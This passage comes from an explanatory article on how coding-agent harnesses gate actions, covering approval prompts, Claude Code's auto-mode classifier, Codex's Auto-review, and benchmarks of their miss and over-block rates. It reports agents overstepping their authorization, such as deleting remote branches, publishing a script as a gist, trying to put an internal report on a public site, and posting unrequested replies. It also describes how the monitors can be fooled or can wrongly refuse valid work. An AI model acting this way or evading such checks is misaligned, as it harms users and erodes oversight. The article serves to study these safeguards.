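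Yan's results are less encouraging about standing permission. The rule writers could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This postponed most decisions until the agent acted, and people then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. A developer who plans to settle questions about pushes and replies in advance may also end up leaving most of them until the agent acts.

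### When a prompt is worth showing

The share of unwanted actions that people catch is the *q* in the ask-or-act rule. In the earlier example, the agent had a 10% chance of posting replies that the user didn't want, at a cost of 30 minutes, so a one-minute question that always caught the mistake saved 3 minutes. With *q* = 0.136, it saves

0.136 × 0.1 × 30 ≈ 0.41 minutes,

which is less than the minute it takes. With the 5% rate from late in a session, the saving falls to 0.15 minutes. The user would have to catch at least a third of the mistakes for the question to be worth asking, and at the 60% implied by Yan's experiment it would save 1.8 minutes.

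The one-minute estimate assumes that the user reads the question. Someone who clicks "yes" without reading loses perhaps five seconds (0.08 minutes), and even a 13.6% chance of catching a mistake is worth that much time. So the low rate alone doesn't show that prompts are useless. But each prompt seems to make people less attentive to later ones, and the agent does nothing until someone clicks. A harness therefore gets more protection from prompts if it saves them for the few actions that matter.

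A plain-language question about scope will probably work better than a routine prompt. The agent could ask once, "Shall I push these three fixes and post these two replies?", with the diff and the replies attached, instead of prompting the developer fifty times. The question describes results that the developer understands and is likely to have an opinion about. The 39% rejection rate for plans and the results of Yan's experiment both suggest this would help, but neither measures how often developers catch an unwanted reply, so the size of the improvement is a guess.

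### How auto mode reviews an action

When auto mode is on, the classifier reviews each action that Claude Code doesn't already treat as safe. Anthropic first ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now uses Sonnet 5 by default. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's tool calls, but the harness removes the agent's explanations and tool results.

Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. It leaves out the results so that hostile instructions planted in a file or web page don't reach the classifier. Without the results, however, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or made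 it up.

When Anthropic tried other arrangements, the classifier did worse on overeager actions if it saw the explanations and results. Showing it only the tool calls let fewer dangerous actions through, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier answers only yes or no and is instructed to err toward blocking. If it allows the action, the harness runs it. If not, the classifier processes the same material again and reasons before answering. Most actions pass the first stage and skip this slower step.

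The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, even if it serves the user's goal. They count "Can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. This standard is narrower than agency law, which recognizes implied authorization.

Two cases from Anthropic's internal log show how the rule applies. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode is meant to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. In the other case, an agent wrote a command to share a debugging script by publishing it as a gist. Auto mode treats this as a leak because the user may consider the script confidential.

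When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to prompting the user for approval.

### Current rules for pushes and comments

The rule for pushes has loosened since the launch. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduced some of the original defaults in March. They blocked any push straight to `main`, because it would bypass review, and required the agent to use a new branch instead. They allowed pushes to the session's working branch. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a later version also allowed routine pushes to `main`. Since version 2.1.211, auto mode has allowed pushes to any branch of the working repository except those whose names, such as `production`, mark them as deployment targets. A team that relied on the classifier to keep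 agents off `main` now has to use branch protection or a rule of its own.

In other ways the checks have become stricter. In August, Anthropic announced that the classifier also checks whether the destination of a push or pull request is public, private or trusted. A commit that is routine in a team's private repository may be a leak in a public one. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it and asked the user what to do.

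The table shows how the defaults in Anthropic's current documentation apply to work on a pull request.

| Action | Default in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Push to the pull request's branch | Allowed |
| Push to `main` | Allowed |
| Force-push, or delete a remote branch | Blocked unless the user names the action and the branch |
| Open a pull request that matches the request | Allowed |
| Open a pull request in someone else's repository | Blocked unless the user names it |
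| Merge a pull request that no person has approved | Blocked |
| Reply to a reviewer | On neither list |
| Reply with internal details in a public repository | Blocked unless the user authorized those details for those readers |
| Post a comment that is a command to a bot | Blocked |
| Resolve a thread, or request another review | On neither list |

The rules on comments mostly cover leaks, such as internal file paths, code names and customers' email addresses, and commands that trigger other software, such as `atlantis apply`. They don't cover an ordinary reply that the user never asked for. The classifier checks an action against the blocked list before it checks the user's intent, which suggests that a harmless-looking reply usually goes through. In the case of the seven review comments, auto mode would probably let the agent explain the 30-second wait in the developer's name, even if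 the explanation was a guess.

A developer who wants to see replies before the agent posts them has to say so or add a rule that requires approval for comments, like the one for `git push`.

Some enthusiastic users of auto mode don't let it communicate with other people unchecked. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) includes an interview with Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all coding. When Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, Zhou turns auto mode off and checks each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. Anthropic chose both customers for a promotional article, so they don't represent users in general, but their caution is notable because they had reason to praise the product.

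### What the classifier misses

Anthropic tested the launch version on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 overeager actions from real sessions. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. Adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%, but it also reversed some correct blocks, so the share of overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

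The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, about nine of them misses, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any unwanted comments that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had authorized it. One user had said "clean up the PR", and the classifier accepted this as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. According to the current documentation, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Users can therefore avoid some of these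 mistakes by naming the operations they want instead of using vague phrases like "clean up".

Even with a low false-positive rate, most blocks can be mistakes if overeager actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are overeager. At the reported rates, the classifier would catch about 8 of them and block about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. A mistaken block usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way. But users who see mostly mistaken blocks may start overriding them by habit, just as they approve prompts by habit.

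Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is probably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August, it argued that auto mode is safer than the way a typical user handles approval prompts. Both claims can be true, since few people seem to review that carefully. In August, the company still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

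Willison objects to relying on a model to review agents' actions at all, because it may allow an action one time and block the same action the next. He would rather run agents in a sandbox that restricts their file and network access by fixed rules. The sandbox is more predictable, but it can't determine whether the user wants a particular reply posted.

### Deliberately ambiguous requests

The first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a much higher miss rate. In April, the researchers gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine operations work. The user's intent was clear, but the requests left open the exact target, how far the effects might spread or how risky the action was. The researchers compared the agents' 253 changes with a predefined correct answer and found that auto mode had failed to stop 81.0% of the changes that went too far.

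The classifier didn't review some changes, which raised its overall miss rate. But it did little better on the changes it reviewed, missing 70.3% of those that went too far and blocking 31.9% of those that were fine.

| Test of auto mode | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands, August | 11% | Not reported |
| Real overeager actions, March | 17% | 0.4% of ordinary tool calls |
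| Ambiguous requests, April, all changes | 81.0% | Not reported |
| Ambiguous requests, April, reviewed changes only | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that somebody had already recognized as a problem, such as a force-push or a deletion. In the stress test, an action could look ordinary and be wrong only because it affected the wrong object. If the user asks for "the old release" to be removed and two releases are old, a reviewer who reads only the request and the command can't tell whether the command deletes the right one.

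The gap in false positives has a similar explanation. Anthropic's 10,000 calls came from everyday work, much of it obviously safe. In the stress test, every action changed something, and the requests contained little to help the classifier separate acceptable changes from the rest.

Neither figure gives the miss rate for an average developer. The 81.0% comes from a stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests, and the 17% comes from Anthropic's own staff. The stress test is probably the closer comparison for an instruction like "address the comments", because the danger lies in what the user left out. Both tests used an early version of the classifier. Since then, Anthropic has worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to make it harder to fool. The share of Apollo's attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%, but these attacks imitated serious sabotage and data theft,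 so the improvement may not extend to vague requests.

A reviewer might make better decisions with more information about what a command does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reviewer that sees each command's effects in an isolated copy of the environment before deciding whether to approve it. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks, compared with at least 14.8% for six existing systems.

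### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It analyzed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only data from users who had agreed to this analysis. A model scored how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm score of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode included harm at or above that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

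This is useful because the users had real projects to protect, unlike the paid testers. But the users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because they were working on production systems, where any mistake is more serious. If many people switch to manual review for delicate work, as Kai Zhou does, manual sessions would include more of this high-risk work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the share with serious harm will look smaller in auto mode.

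Many of these users also review fewer commands than "manual approval" suggests. Some have rules that let most shell commands run without a prompt, and auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules. Part of auto mode's advantage may come from reviewing commands that nobody was reviewing before. That would benefit those users, but it wouldn't show that the classifier judges better than a person who reads the prompt.

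Like Anthropic's monitoring rates, these percentages are weak evidence about unwanted comments, because a misleading reply to a reviewer would probably score near the bottom of the severity scale.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released its own version, called Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. It has to ask for approval to do anything outside those limits. With Auto-review, the request goes to a separate agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

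The reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything. This gives it a better chance of identifying which branch or job the user meant, but also exposes it to the agent's own account of events, which Anthropic chose to remove from its classifier's input.

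*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on OpenAI's internal use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

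OpenAI's Auto-review approved about 99% of requests, more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of inattention, since an automatic reviewer, which can't get tired, can have one too. The share of bad requests a reviewer refuses matters more. Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic examples of overeager behavior. Anthropic's classifier caught 83%, but the two rates can't be compared directly because Anthropic's examples came from real sessions.

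OpenAI's examples and the automatic reviewer's policy both focus on unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve an action if the risk is low, or if the risk is high and the user has given enough authorization. So for a low-risk action, it may not matter whether the user authorized it. A polite reply to a code reviewer exposes no secrets and deletes nothing, so it would probably be approved even if the developer had never thought of sending one.

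A user can overrule a refusal, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry and may still refuse it if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Limiting approval to the exact action avoids a mistake Anthropic found in its own classifier, which sometimes treated approval of one action as covering the next. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and report that human and automated testers found cases where it approved commands it should have refused.

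### Refusing valid permission

All of these results would look better if the reviewer blocked more actions. But refusing a push the user asked for is also a mistake, and users who see this often may turn the review off. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) introduced AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark that measures both how often a reviewer allows actions it should block and how often it blocks actions it should allow.

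Each of its 50 written scenarios keeps the action the same and changes only the evidence that someone permitted it. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee has authority to issue refunds and forbidden after a manager withdraws that authority. Every scenario has two versions where the action is allowed and two where it isn't, so a reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets half the versions wrong. Three security experts labeled the versions independently and agreed on 186 of 200.

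Two of the eight reviewers tested got all 160 test cases right, so models can judge authorization well when given the evidence. Most of the others made both kinds of mistake, approving some forbidden actions and blocking some permitted ones. One model built to detect harmful content let through 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, because nothing in their content was harmful. An unwanted reply on a pull request poses the same difficulty, since its content can be harmless even when nobody authorized it.

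The benchmark also includes 1,215 test requests based on formal access rules, such as who may open a folder. The best single reviewer, the open model Qwen3.5-27B, wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. When Jing and colleagues added a second reviewer and required both to agree, this eliminated the wrong approval, but the second reviewer also refused 171 valid requests that the first had approved, more than a fifth of the total. A team that adds a second check to every push can expect it to block some valid ones, although how many depends heavily on the pair of reviewers. In another pairing, a stronger second reviewer removed 260 wrong approvals and refused only eight valid requests.

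When the researchers asked a smaller model to explain its decision in a set format, it failed to give a usable answer in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run. The system blocked the action each time, which made the reviewer look very cautious even though it hadn't judged those actions. Forcing the model to follow the format fixed this, but it then refused some valid requests that had passed under a simpler form of review.

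Claude Code blocks an action if the classifier returns no verdict. This is the safer choice for a force-push, but it means that neither a user whose push is blocked nor a researcher who counts blocks as correct decisions can assume the classifier found the push unauthorized.

Jing and colleagues did not test auto mode or Codex's Auto-review, and their scenarios state who granted a permission and whether it still applies. A developer who types "address the comments" states neither, so the automatic reviewer has to infer both.
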